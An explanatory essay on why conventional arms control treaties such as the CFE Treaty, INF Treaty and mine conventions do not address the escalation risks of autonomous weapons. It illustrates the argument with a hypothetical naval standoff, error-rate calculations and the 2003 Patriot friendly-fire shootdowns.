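# Why conventional arms control treaties do not address the escalation risks of autonomous weapons

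## Autonomous weapons, arms control and unintended escalation

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies and selects targets and applies force to them without intervention by a human operator. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that the weapon's sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or radar emissions, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The people who deploy and activate the weapon know this profile, but they do not choose the moment it fires or the particular object it strikes, and they do not know in advance which object will match.

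Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by AWS* that most definitions of autonomous weapons rest on selecting and engaging targets without a human. The United States wrote this idea into policy in 2012, in Pentagon directive 3000.09. Under the 2023 revision, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it, so long as the weapon needs no further input to attack.

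A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person chooses the target. The Switchblade 600 is an American loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area before diving on a target. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), operators of earlier versions did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive. If the radio link failed, the guidance system could keep pursuing the target the operator had already chosen.

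Mines are harder to exclude from the definition. During the American Civil War, Confederate forces buried the "Rains Patent", a sheet-iron mine that exploded when a Union soldier put enough weight on it, without anyone selecting him as a target. Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons* uses the device to show that simple autonomy is old, and the ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. The definition given above adds "identifies" to the ICRC's, which is a reason to treat automatic mines separately, since a pressure fuse cannot distinguish a civilian from a soldier of the same weight. The distinction is one of convenience, but it is also practical because mines have their own treaties.

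Some software only makes recommendations. UNODA's *What are LAWS?*, an explainer from the United Nations disarmament office, gives the example of a computer vision system that draws its operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them. The ICRC also leaves such decision-support tools out of its definition. Klare (2020), in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, warns that software advising commanders could propose extreme responses to ambiguous signals. However, a person still has to act on the advice.

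### One weapon, several modes

Weapons are hard to sort into autonomous and non-autonomous models because autonomy belongs to particular functions and to the way a force chooses to use them. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (Klare, 2019) describes Sea Hunter, a crewless American vessel that can steer itself across an ocean, search for submarines on its own, and report what it finds to people ashore. It isn't an autonomous weapon, because it doesn't attack anything.

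The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft, can switch between direct human control and autonomous operation without any change to its hardware. Normally a sailor controls it directly. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the sailor switches it to an automatic mode, and the gun engages them faster than any human could (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

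Specialists have terms for these levels of human involvement. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each target or specific group of targets before the weapon attacks, which roughly matches the Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous". With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks unless a supervisor stops it. "Out of the loop" means that no one supervises the attack. Israel's Harpy drone, which can circle for hours looking for enemy radars and destroy those it finds, has been close to this last category since the early 1990s.

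Even the boundaries between these levels are somewhat blurry. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a specific tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. The attack looks semi-autonomous because a person selected the group. But by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then hunts them one by one, it is far from clear that the original human choice still covers its attacks.

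The same article discusses the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview its chief executive described a stricter arrangement in which the operator makes the final call on every strike. *Just Security* concludes that what makes a weapon autonomous is partly "the choice to let it do so". By contrast, states agreed on a working characterization in Geneva in September 2026 under which, according to the chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript, what matters is what a system is capable of doing. By that test, an Altius would seem to count as autonomous even when a person approves every shot.

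A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to their operators, and some analysts considered this the first autonomous attack on people. The manufacturer disputes the description, saying that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. The drone's capabilities alone do not establish whether it attacked autonomously in Libya.

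Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive, would drop the "loop" language. He argues that it implies constant human oversight, which many ordinary missiles also lack because nobody can overrule them after launch. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise that judgment when authorising a mission. This seems right as an account of who is responsible, but the risk of escalation also depends on when the judgment is made. A Harpy may find its target radar hours after launch, and in a crisis the government that sent it may by then no longer want that radar destroyed.

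### Two aims of arms control

Arms control covers agreements between states to restrain the development, production, deployment or use of weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts these agreements by the stage at which they apply. Some keep a technology from spreading, some ban making or stockpiling a weapon, some limit how many a state may own, and some restrict only its use in war. "Conventional" arms control covers all weapons other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones, including new weapons such as drone swarms running the latest software.

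States have pursued arms control for two different reasons. One is to limit suffering once a war has begun. For this reason, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons, prohibits weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. Surgeons cannot easily find a splinter of glass, for example, and the extra suffering this causes has no military benefit.

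The other reason for arms control is to make war less likely, or less likely to escalate. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, is the classic statement of this idea. It describes arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to reduce the likelihood of war, its scope and violence if it occurs, and the cost of preparing for it. Enemies who agree on nothing else may still share an interest in avoiding an unintended war. Cold War measures of this kind included the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow and, from 1972, limits on nuclear arsenals. States have also applied the idea to conventional forces. The signatories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty mainly wanted to avoid a ruinous race to build warships.

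A single agreement can both limit suffering in war and reduce the risk of escalation, and Schelling and Halperin's phrase "scope and violence" covers both aims. But a weapon can matter for one aim and not the other. No government would start a war because it feared weapons that wound with glass splinters, though banning them limits suffering. A very accurate missile that could destroy an enemy's radars in ten minutes might spare nearly every civilian and still give that enemy a strong reason to shoot first.

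### An encounter at sea

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. To see its different forms, suppose that two rival states, Blue and Red, both claim a strait but are not at war. A Blue frigate is patrolling with several armed, uncrewed boats, and a Red ship is following them.

The escalation is deliberate if Blue's captain, on orders from the capital, fires on the Red ship to drive it off, knowing that this will make the dispute more violent.

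Now suppose that Blue merely sends its boats to follow a submarine that carries some of Red's nuclear missiles. Blue considers this routine surveillance, but Red's admirals conclude that Blue is preparing to destroy the missiles. They put their forces on alert, or do something worse. This is inadvertent escalation, because Blue intended the act but did not foresee its effect. Klare similarly asked in 2019 whether a "wolfpack" of uncrewed submarine hunters might provoke a captain into launching nuclear missiles for fear of losing them.

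In a third version, the software on one of Blue's boats mistakes a Red helicopter for an incoming missile and shoots it down. This is an unintended engagement, an attack on a target that the commander did not mean to attack. One stated purpose of the Pentagon's 2012 directive was to avoid such events. Its list of possible causes, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes human error, coding mistakes, degraded communications and enemy cyberattack. An unintended engagement is not in itself escalation, and Red might accept an apology. If Red shoots back and the fighting spreads, the escalation is accidental, because the act that began it was not intended.

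"Unintended escalation" covers both inadvertent and accidental escalation. A miscalculation is a decision based on a wrong estimate of an adversary's intentions, capabilities or likely response. It can contribute to both unintended and deliberate escalation. Red miscalculates if it responds to the loss of its helicopter as though it were the start of an offensive. Blue miscalculates if it escalates on purpose, wrongly expecting Red to back down.

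The harm a mistake does depends partly on crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. If either fleet could sink the other with a first strike, Red's admirals would risk losing their fleet by taking an hour to find out whether a software fault brought down the helicopter. They would have time to investigate if both fleets could survive a first strike.

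### Where the treaties may fall short

The claim that conventional arms control does not address the escalation risks of autonomous weapons has three independent parts. The first is that existing treaties regulate objects and effects, such as the number of tanks a state may own or the kind of wound a weapon may cause. The second is that the escalation risks come from how the software behaves when it meets something unexpected, such as the other side's software, and how people on the other side interpret that behaviour. The third is that the current talks in Geneva concern conduct in war more than how wars start or spread.

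Autonomous weapons are still subject to international humanitarian law, which obliges forces in armed conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, act proportionately and take precautions, whatever technology they use. The parties to the CCW reaffirmed in 2019 that this law covers autonomous weapons, and in the ICRC's view it already prohibits some of them outright. Even Russia, which sees no need for new restrictions, said in September 2026 that the law fully applies, according to a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Some limits on equipment also apply, so a state that has renounced blinding lasers remains bound by that promise when software does the aiming.

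The claim is easiest to overstate when it comes to the Geneva talks. Klare complained in 2020 that efforts to control these technologies dealt with harm to civilians, attacks on infrastructure and the reliability of military AI, but not the risk of nuclear escalation. In November 2026, the Geneva talks received a two-year mandate to draft an instrument, which, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports, may or may not be binding. A rule written to protect civilians can also prevent escalation. If it requires that an operator be able to call off an attack, the operator might call off the one on Red's helicopter. Supporters of a complete ban have argued for years that it would help to prevent unintended escalation as well as violations of humanitarian law.

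However, the places where autonomous weapons trouble humanitarian lawyers least are often places where rival forces meet. The ICRC reports that militaries generally use these weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always under live supervision. Horowitz likewise expects autonomy to work best where the battlefield is "cleaner", and thinks it is easier to show that a weapon can identify ships and planes than to show that it can identify combatants. Open water and the air above it fit that description. In the strait, there is also no armed conflict yet for humanitarian law to govern. Blue's boat could carry a lawful weapon, with a target profile limited to military objects, a hundred miles from the nearest civilian, and still shoot down the helicopter.

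## What existing weapons treaties define, count and ban

Before states can limit a weapon, they have to agree on how to define it. They then set a ceiling or a ban, and each party declares what it owns. Inspectors check the declarations, and the parties need some way to respond if one of them cheats. Few treaties include all these steps; the ban on blinding lasers, for instance, works without inspectors.

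Suppose Blue, the state with the uncrewed boats in the disputed strait, also keeps an armed uncrewed aircraft at a land base. The aircraft has fixed wings, carries guided missiles and takes off from a runway. A pilot on the ground flies it by radio and chooses every target. One night, technicians install software that lets it search an area and attack whatever matches its target profile, without anyone's approval. The software does not change the aircraft's shape, weight, engine or missiles.

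In *Modernizing Arms Control*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) ask whether future agreements on military AI should regulate objects or behaviour. Blue's update changed only the behaviour of its aircraft, so it is a fair test of what existing treaties regulate.

### Counting tanks from the Atlantic to the Urals

The sixteen members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, in November 1990. According to the text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), the parties wanted a stable balance of forces at lower levels and, "as a matter of high priority", an end to the capability for surprise attack. The treaty sought crisis stability through numerical limits that would leave neither alliance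 strong enough to overrun the other.

The parties limited five kinds of equipment on land between the Atlantic and the Urals.

| Category | Main tests in the definition | Ceiling for each alliance | Ceiling for any one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | At least 16.5 tonnes, with a gun of at least 75 mm that turns through 360 degrees | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Armour and cross-country mobility; most carry an infantry squad or a heavy gun | 30,000 | 20,000 |
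| Artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 mm or more | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | Fixed or variable-geometry wings, with weapons and equipment to engage targets | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | Guided weapons and an integrated system for aiming them | 2,000 | 1,500 |

Most of these tests concern things an inspector can see or measure. Even the weight of a tank is defined, and it excludes fuel, ammunition and the crew. To prevent arguments about borderline cases, the parties also listed existing types by name, including the Leopard 2 and T-72 tanks and the F-16 and MiG-29 aircraft. They agreed that every version of a listed tank or aircraft counts as that type.

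Each party then told the others how many of these weapons it had, of which types, and in which units and locations. It updated the figures every year and reported any change of ten percent or more in a unit's holdings. Equipment above the ceiling for active units had to stay in storage sites with a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high and no more than three gates. Apart from a small allowance for maintenance, a state could not take tanks out of these sites without giving 42 days' notice. An army preparing a surprise attack would therefore have had to move a large amount of equipment that other states were tracking.

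A State Department report, sent to the US Senate with the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), describes how the inspections worked. Inspectors named the site they wanted to visit only after arriving at an agreed point of entry, and the host then had to take them there. Each party had to accept a quota of visits equal to 10 to 20 percent of its units and sites, depending on the period. Inspectors could also ask to search an area where the host had declared nothing. The host could refuse, but then had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no equipment limited by the treaty.

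Inspectors had no automatic right to enter a building whose doors were less than two metres wide, presumably because a tank would not fit through them. Such a building could still hold a computer with new targeting software, and an inspector could not tell from the hardware alone how the aircraft would behave.

If the numbers were wrong, a party could raise the matter in the Joint Consultative Group. All the parties sat in the group and it decided by consensus, so the accused state could block any finding against it. The treaty provides no fines or sanctions, and in practice the main penalty for cheating was that the other parties might stop complying too. A party can withdraw on 150 days' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The one example the treaty gives is another state building up the same five kinds of weapon outside the treaty's limits.

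This was enough for some years. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025), the parties had destroyed about 60,000 heavy weapons by the mid-1990s. NATO puts the total at more than 100,000.

### Blue installs its update

Under the CFE Treaty, Blue's aircraft was a combat aircraft before the update and still is. The definition requires wings, weapons and the equipment to engage targets. It does not mention a crew or who chooses the targets. If Blue had instead given an F-16 software to fly and fight by itself, the aircraft would be another version of the F-16 under the treaty.

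For the same reason, a tank without a crew is still a tank. Smaller ground vehicles are harder to classify. A two-tonne armed robot is too light to be a tank, has no 75 mm gun and carries no infantry squad, so it fits none of the narrower classes of armoured combat vehicle. It may still fit the general description, a self-propelled vehicle with armour and cross-country capability, which takes precedence according to the State Department's report. This uncertainty comes from the robot's size and would be just as great if a soldier aimed the gun by remote control.

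So Blue cannot use autonomy to get around the ceiling. That gives some protection against escalation, because a surprise attack needs large numbers of weapons and the ceiling limits autonomous aircraft along with all the others. But the ceiling does not limit the software change that Blue has just made. Blue and Red could each own a thousand combat aircraft and comply with the ceiling, while Blue's aircraft attack within seconds of detecting a target and Red's wait for orders. Red's admirals would have had 42 days' notice of tanks leaving a storage site, but they get no notice of the software change.

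The negotiators expected weapons technology to change. The State Department's report describes a battle tank definition that sets a general description of the tank's role above the figures for weight and calibre. If a state built a vehicle that did a tank's job with a smaller but more capable gun, the Joint Consultative Group could agree to change the figures. The negotiators added a clause on wheeled tanks because Italy was developing one, the Centauro. They also understood the phrase "other weapons of destruction", in the aircraft definition, to cover future weapons that fire no projectile. Their procedure for covering new weapons would not help much with Blue's aircraft, though, because the treaty already covers it and has no further category to move it into.

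The definition of an attack helicopter comes closest to a rule about targeting, because it requires guided weapons and an integrated fire control and aiming system. A state could remove the guided-weapons capability from some multi-purpose helicopters and have them reclassified as support helicopters, which do not count towards the ceiling. Other parties could send inspectors to watch the certification. This is fairly close to regulating a capability, but the capability depended on physical equipment that mechanics had to remove.

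A footnote set out how a state could convert the MT-LB, a lightly armoured Soviet vehicle, into one outside the limits. The state had to remove the seats along the left-hand side and weld the ammunition racks to the wall and floor at six points or more, so that an infantry squad could no longer ride in it. Undoing the welds takes time and leaves marks, whereas Blue could uninstall its update before inspectors arrived and reinstall it after they left.

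### How the treaty came apart

The treaty declined because of political disputes, not software. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, after most parties refused to ratify an updated version while Russian troops remained in Moldova and Georgia. Moldova, Georgia and NATO's members stopped applying the treaty to Russia at the end of 2011, and Ukraine followed in 2015. Russia left on 7 November 2023, a move that SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, said "did not come as a surprise".

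The Dutch government keeps the official record of the treaty. Overheid.nl's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* lists only Russia as having left, but most of the page consists of suspension notices from other states. Belgium argued in its notice that Russia's withdrawal removed the reciprocity on which Belgium's consent was based. Belarus first suspended the treaty only towards Poland and the Czech Republic, then suspended it entirely in June 2024.

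In *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, Simonet (2025) concludes that the treaty is over. The German Federal Foreign Office disagrees, at least formally. It says that suspending the treaty does not terminate it, that the parties could revive it if Russia changed its conduct, and that Germany intends to stay within its old ceilings anyway. Simonet seems closer to the truth in practice, since the two sides that the treaty was supposed to balance no longer apply it to each other. No replacement is in sight either. In December 2026 the head of Russia's arms control delegation in Vienna told a state news agency that talks with the West on conventional arms were unworkable until the causes of the current security crisis had been addressed, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026).

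The German Federal Foreign Office also writes that conventional arms control now serves primarily to prevent unintended escalation, minimise risks and create transparency. Parts of the CFE Treaty would suit that purpose, because knowing where the other side normally keeps its forces makes it easier to tell an exercise from an invasion. But the treaty's ceilings would not protect a helicopter that software has mistaken for a missile. They also apply only to forces on land, so they would not have covered Blue's boats even when the treaty worked best.

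### Export rules

Two other agreements use similar categories of weapon but apply them to the arms trade. The General Assembly created the voluntary UN Register of Conventional Arms in 1991. Each year governments report how many weapons they have imported and exported in seven categories, and they may also report what they hold or buy at home. The register was meant to make a build-up of arms less alarming by giving neighbouring countries warning of it.

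Since a 2016 review, the Register's combat aircraft category has listed uncrewed aircraft separately. This is the clearest case of diplomats updating an old list for new technology, but the entry depends on whether anyone sits in the aircraft. Blue's aircraft was uncrewed both before and after its software update, so it stays under the same heading. Blue also has nothing new to report, because installing software at home is not a transfer.

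The Arms Trade Treaty binds its members. *Uncrewed military systems*, a training course from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, lists more than 110 parties and eight categories of weapon: the Register's seven plus small arms and light weapons. Russia has never signed the treaty. The United States signed it in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify it.

Before approving an export, a party to the treaty must assess whether the weapons would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether the buyer could use them to commit serious violations of humanitarian law. On the first ground, a government could properly refuse to sell an autonomous aircraft to Blue because it would make the crisis in the strait more dangerous. Of the agreements discussed here that are still in operation, the treaty comes closest to requiring an exporter to consider escalation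 before transferring a weapon.

But the duty applies only to the listed weapons, their ammunition and certain parts, and the treaty does not list software. If Blue had bought its aircraft abroad, the seller's government would have assessed a remotely piloted aircraft at the time of the sale. The treaty would not require a new assessment if the manufacturer sent the targeting update two years later. The seller's country might still require an export licence for the software.

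### Banning a wound and banning a trigger

Some treaties set no ceilings or categories. In 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible loss of sight that leaves a person with vision worse than 20/200, measured using both eyes. Accidental blinding, for example by a laser rangefinder, does not violate the protocol.

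The protocol on blinding lasers has no verification system, but it has held. CNAS attributes this partly to the protocol's narrow scope. Armies can still use dazzlers, which blind people only temporarily, so they gave up little of military value. CNAS also notes that the ban has lasted even though it is not obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed. States seem to find a clear rule easier to keep than a perfectly consistent one.

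Blue's aircraft carries missiles, so it falls outside the protocol both before and after the update. If the aircraft had a dazzler, and the new software raised its power and aimed the beam at soldiers' eyes to destroy their sight, the update would turn the dazzler into a prohibited weapon. The protocol would prohibit it because of the injury, regardless of whether a person or software aimed the beam.

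The 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines comes much closer to addressing autonomy, because a weapon's legality can depend on who or what triggers it. The convention bans mines that explode because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, is legal when a soldier fires it by wire or radio but illegal when fitted with a tripwire, because the victim then sets it off.

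The convention does not cover Blue's aircraft, which is not a munition placed on the ground. But suppose Blue also owns small explosive drones that land beside a road and wait. The convention allows them as long as an operator watches through the camera and decides when to detonate them. A software update that made them explode whenever the camera detected a person walking past would arguably turn them into anti-personnel mines, which the convention bans, without any change to the hardware. The US Army faced the same problem with Spider, a networked munition that a soldier fires by remote control. Early plans included a "battlefield override" that would have let victims set it off. The Army later dropped this feature, even though the United States has never joined the convention.

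The convention is a real but small exception to the claim that weapons treaties ignore who makes the decision to attack. If Blue sets its roadside drones to react only to vehicles, they are legal again, because the convention does not cover anti-vehicle mines, as Brookings notes. A sentry gun that fires at anyone who approaches is not a mine either, since it does not explode. The governments that agreed to the convention were concerned with farmers and children who step on mines long after a war, not with how a war might start.

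The convention has also begun to lose members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus, gave notice in the summer of 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention. Several other parties objected, because the text has no provision for suspension and delays any withdrawal by a state at war until the fighting ends. All these governments had decided that they needed mines, and none complained that the definition of a mine was unclear. Their decisions fit CNAS's finding that a weapon's military value matters most in whether states will give it up.

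### When is a drone a cruise missile?

Whether an aircraft had a pilot on board briefly mattered in a dispute between governments over the 1987 INF Treaty. The treaty eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. It defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays in the air through aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it covered those launched from the ground to deliver weapons. The negotiators had missiles in mind, but twenty years later the United States was flying armed drones that also had nobody on board, stayed in the air on wings and delivered weapons.

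In 2014, shortly after the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, the Russian Foreign Ministry responded with its own accusations. In a statement quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2014), it claimed that American armed drones were "evidently" covered by the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile. Moscow had an obvious motive to find American violations at that moment, but that does not make its reading of the text wrong. The Arms Control Association reported a similar Russian complaint and noted that the State Department's report did not mention the dispute.

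The United States answered that these drones are not necessarily "unmanned" in the treaty's sense because pilots on the ground fly them, according to the blog post *Shifting military technology and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear treaty* (2018). The Russian state broadcaster RT reported a second US answer, that a cruise missile makes a one-way trip while a drone returns to base.

The first answer, which depends on there being a pilot on the ground, is weak even before Blue's update. Operators can redirect some versions of the American Tomahawk in flight, and nobody thinks that this stops the Tomahawk from being a cruise missile. After the update, the aircraft would fly and attack without a pilot on the ground, so by the same reasoning a legal aircraft would become a prohibited missile.

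The second answer is better, although the definition contains nothing about a return flight. The INF Treaty did not restrict bombers, and an aircraft that lands, reloads and flies again resembles a bomber more than a missile. On this view the update makes no difference, because an autonomous drone also returns. But the Shahed-type drones that Russia launches at Ukraine are one-way attack drones, which can fly more than 1,000 kilometres and destroy themselves on arrival. They would fit the old definition on almost any reading, with or without a remote pilot. The two governments never settled the argument, and the treaty ended when the United States withdrew in August 2019.

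### The one-hour rule

Weapons treaties can regulate how a weapon works after its user has lost control of it, as well as objects and effects. The best example is the 1907 Hague convention on contact mines, which explode when a hull strikes them. Both navies had laid such mines during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and some drifted away and went on sinking merchant ships and fishing boats after the war was over. The convention forbids a navy to lay unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them has lost control of them. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless if it misses its mark.

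The 1907 convention left navies free to own as many contact mines as they liked. It regulated what a mine did after release, when no human was in control of it, which is just what the CFE Treaty and the export rules fail to do for Blue's aircraft. (Agreements on how ships and aircraft should act when they meet also regulate behaviour, but mostly that of crews.)

Several things made such a rule possible. "Harmless" was a simple condition, and an hour was easy to measure. Engineers could meet the requirement with a physical device, such as a plug that dissolved in seawater and flooded the mine. States whose mines did not yet meet the standard promised to convert them as soon as possible. Outsiders could partly check compliance, because a live mine found floating days after a battle was evidence of a breach.

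Navies also gave up little by obeying the rule. A fleet might drop unanchored mines in the path of a pursuing enemy, but the mines were useful for only a few minutes. After that they were as likely to sink a neutral ship or one of the fleet's own. CNAS describes a failure from the same period, when states tried to limit how submarines could attack. They showed restraint at first, but the limits did not fit the way submarines fought, and states abandoned them.

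The CCW's 1996 rules on mines set maximum failure rates for a weapon that nobody is controlling. No more than one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by an aircraft or gun may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Engineers can test a batch of mines against these limits.

Russia, whose mines had helped to cause the problem, did not sign the 1907 convention. The convention applied only if every state in a war was a party to it, and in the First World War both sides mined the open sea on a huge scale. It also applies only in wartime, and Blue and Red are not at war. The International Court of Justice pointed out this limit in 1949, when it ruled on mines that had killed British sailors in the Corfu Channel in peacetime. The court found that Albania had a duty to warn ships of the minefield, but it based this duty on more general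 principles.

The one-hour rule sets when a weapon must stop but not what it may hit before then, which is the more serious limitation for escalation. A time limit would help if a government changed its mind while its Harpy was still circling, but it would not have saved Red's helicopter, which Blue's boat could shoot down in the first minute. To prevent that, a treaty would have to describe how software should and should not choose its targets, and *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) attributes part of the difficulty in Geneva to the need for new diplomatic language.

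Hague Convention VIII of 1907 bans torpedoes that do not become harmless when they have "missed their mark". Torpedoes at the time ran more or less straight and either hit their target or missed. A modern homing torpedo can turn around and search again, so it is no longer clear when it has missed.

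## Accidents and fast interactions between autonomous systems

Red lost its helicopter to a software mistake. A fight could also begin without a mistake, if Blue's and Red's software both worked as designed but reacted to each other in a way that neither navy had foreseen. Better testing helps a good deal against mistaken identity but much less against this kind of reaction, since neither navy can test with the other's software.

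### How a helicopter comes to look like a missile

Suppose Blue's engineers want the boat to defend itself against anti-ship missiles. They gather radar and infrared recordings of missiles, aircraft, ships and seabirds, and use them to train software that scores each new object by how closely it resembles a missile. The boat fires when the score passes a threshold. A high threshold will let some missiles through, while a low one will sometimes make the boat fire at something harmless. The engineers choose a compromise and try the system on a test range, where it does very well.

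In the strait, Red's pilots do things that nobody did on the range. At dusk, one of them flies fast and straight at the boat, a few metres above the water, to get a good look at it. Blue has few recordings of this type of helicopter and none of one flying this way. The readings are closer to those of a missile than to anything else in the training data, so the score passes the threshold and the boat fires, though nothing on board has broken.

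In *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021), Horowitz and Paul Scharre write that AI systems often become unreliable when developers train them on too little data or when people use them outside the setting they were designed for. Such a system can outperform people in the laboratory and then fail badly when conditions change. Armed forces cannot simply collect more data, because the events that matter most to them are rare. A military can film its own helicopters for years and still have no recording of how an adversary's crews will fly in the next crisis.

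A tired sailor could make the same mistake, but a sailor on another ship might not. All fifty of Blue's boats run the same software, so if a second helicopter approaches another boat in the same way that evening, the result will probably be the same. The fault stays in every boat until someone at headquarters works out what happened and switches off the automatic mode.

### One error in ten thousand

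Suppose each of the fifty boats meets one Red aircraft or vessel a day for ninety days, which makes 4,500 encounters. Suppose also that the software wrongly opens fire in one encounter out of 10,000. If p is the probability of an error in one encounter, the chance of getting through that encounter safely is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n independent encounters is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one unintended engagement is

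1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.9999^4,500 ≈ 0.36.

An error rate that seems very low therefore gives Blue more than one chance in three of attacking something by mistake within three months. That chance depends heavily on p, rising to about 99 percent at one error in a thousand and falling to about 4 percent at one in a hundred thousand.

Blue will have trouble finding out which of these figures applies. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below one in 10,000, its engineers would need about 30,000 test encounters without an error. Those encounters would also have to resemble the ones in the strait. If a crisis changes how Red's pilots fly, the true error rate could be ten times what the tests suggested, and the higher rate would apply to all fifty boats at once.

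The formula also assumes that an error in one encounter doesn't make an error in the next more likely, which isn't true when boats share software. For example, the software might fail only in a rare kind of haze that covers the whole strait on one day in 10,000 and makes every boat fire at whatever it meets. Each boat's error rate would still be one in 10,000, and the average number of wrongful attacks over ninety days would still be 0.45. The chance of any mistake in that period would fall from 36 percent to about 0.9 percent, because there would be only ninety separate occasions for one, but a single day of haze would cause fifty wrongful attacks.

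The haze is probably the more dangerous of the two for Blue and Red, even though it is less likely to cause trouble. Red might accept an apology for one helicopter, but fifty boats opening fire on the same evening would look like an offensive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues more generally that institutions that depend on shared models may have correlated failures instead of isolated ones.

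### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best real-world evidence comes from the American Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its computers classify what the radar detects and display the result to operators as icons, as MIT Technology Review explains. The system also sends a coded signal to approaching aircraft, and friendly ones reply automatically, an exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF).

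On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Tornado did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The crew fired, killing both men on board the aircraft.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives several reasons why a Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria in the Patriot's computer were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a loss of power. The battery lacked the codes for a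 second, simpler IFF mode. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the other aircraft around them.

A person decided to fire. The crew had about a minute to decide, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Human approval alone may not prevent such accidents. The crew were in the loop and followed their rules of engagement, but most of what they knew about the target came from the computer that had misclassified it.

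On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18C and killed its pilot, according to FlightGlobal (2004). The Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board (2005) found that the computers had classified one of the two lost aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. More generally, the board blamed the poor performance of the encrypted IFF system. Training exercises had already exposed that weakness, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

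A version of the calculation above can be done with the board's figures. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the coalition had about 60 Patriot units. If every sortie had passed every unit, there would have been roughly 2.5 million chances for a mistake. This is a high upper estimate, but the board also put the number of possible observations in the millions. With 2.5 million chances, an error rate of one in a million would give a 91 percent chance of at least one wrongful attack.

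The Patriots also had very few real targets. They engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during the war, or about one for every 4,500 friendly sorties. The board thought that the largely automatic procedures would suit a heavy missile attack but were poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since the coalition controlled the skies and any aircraft there was almost by definition American or British.

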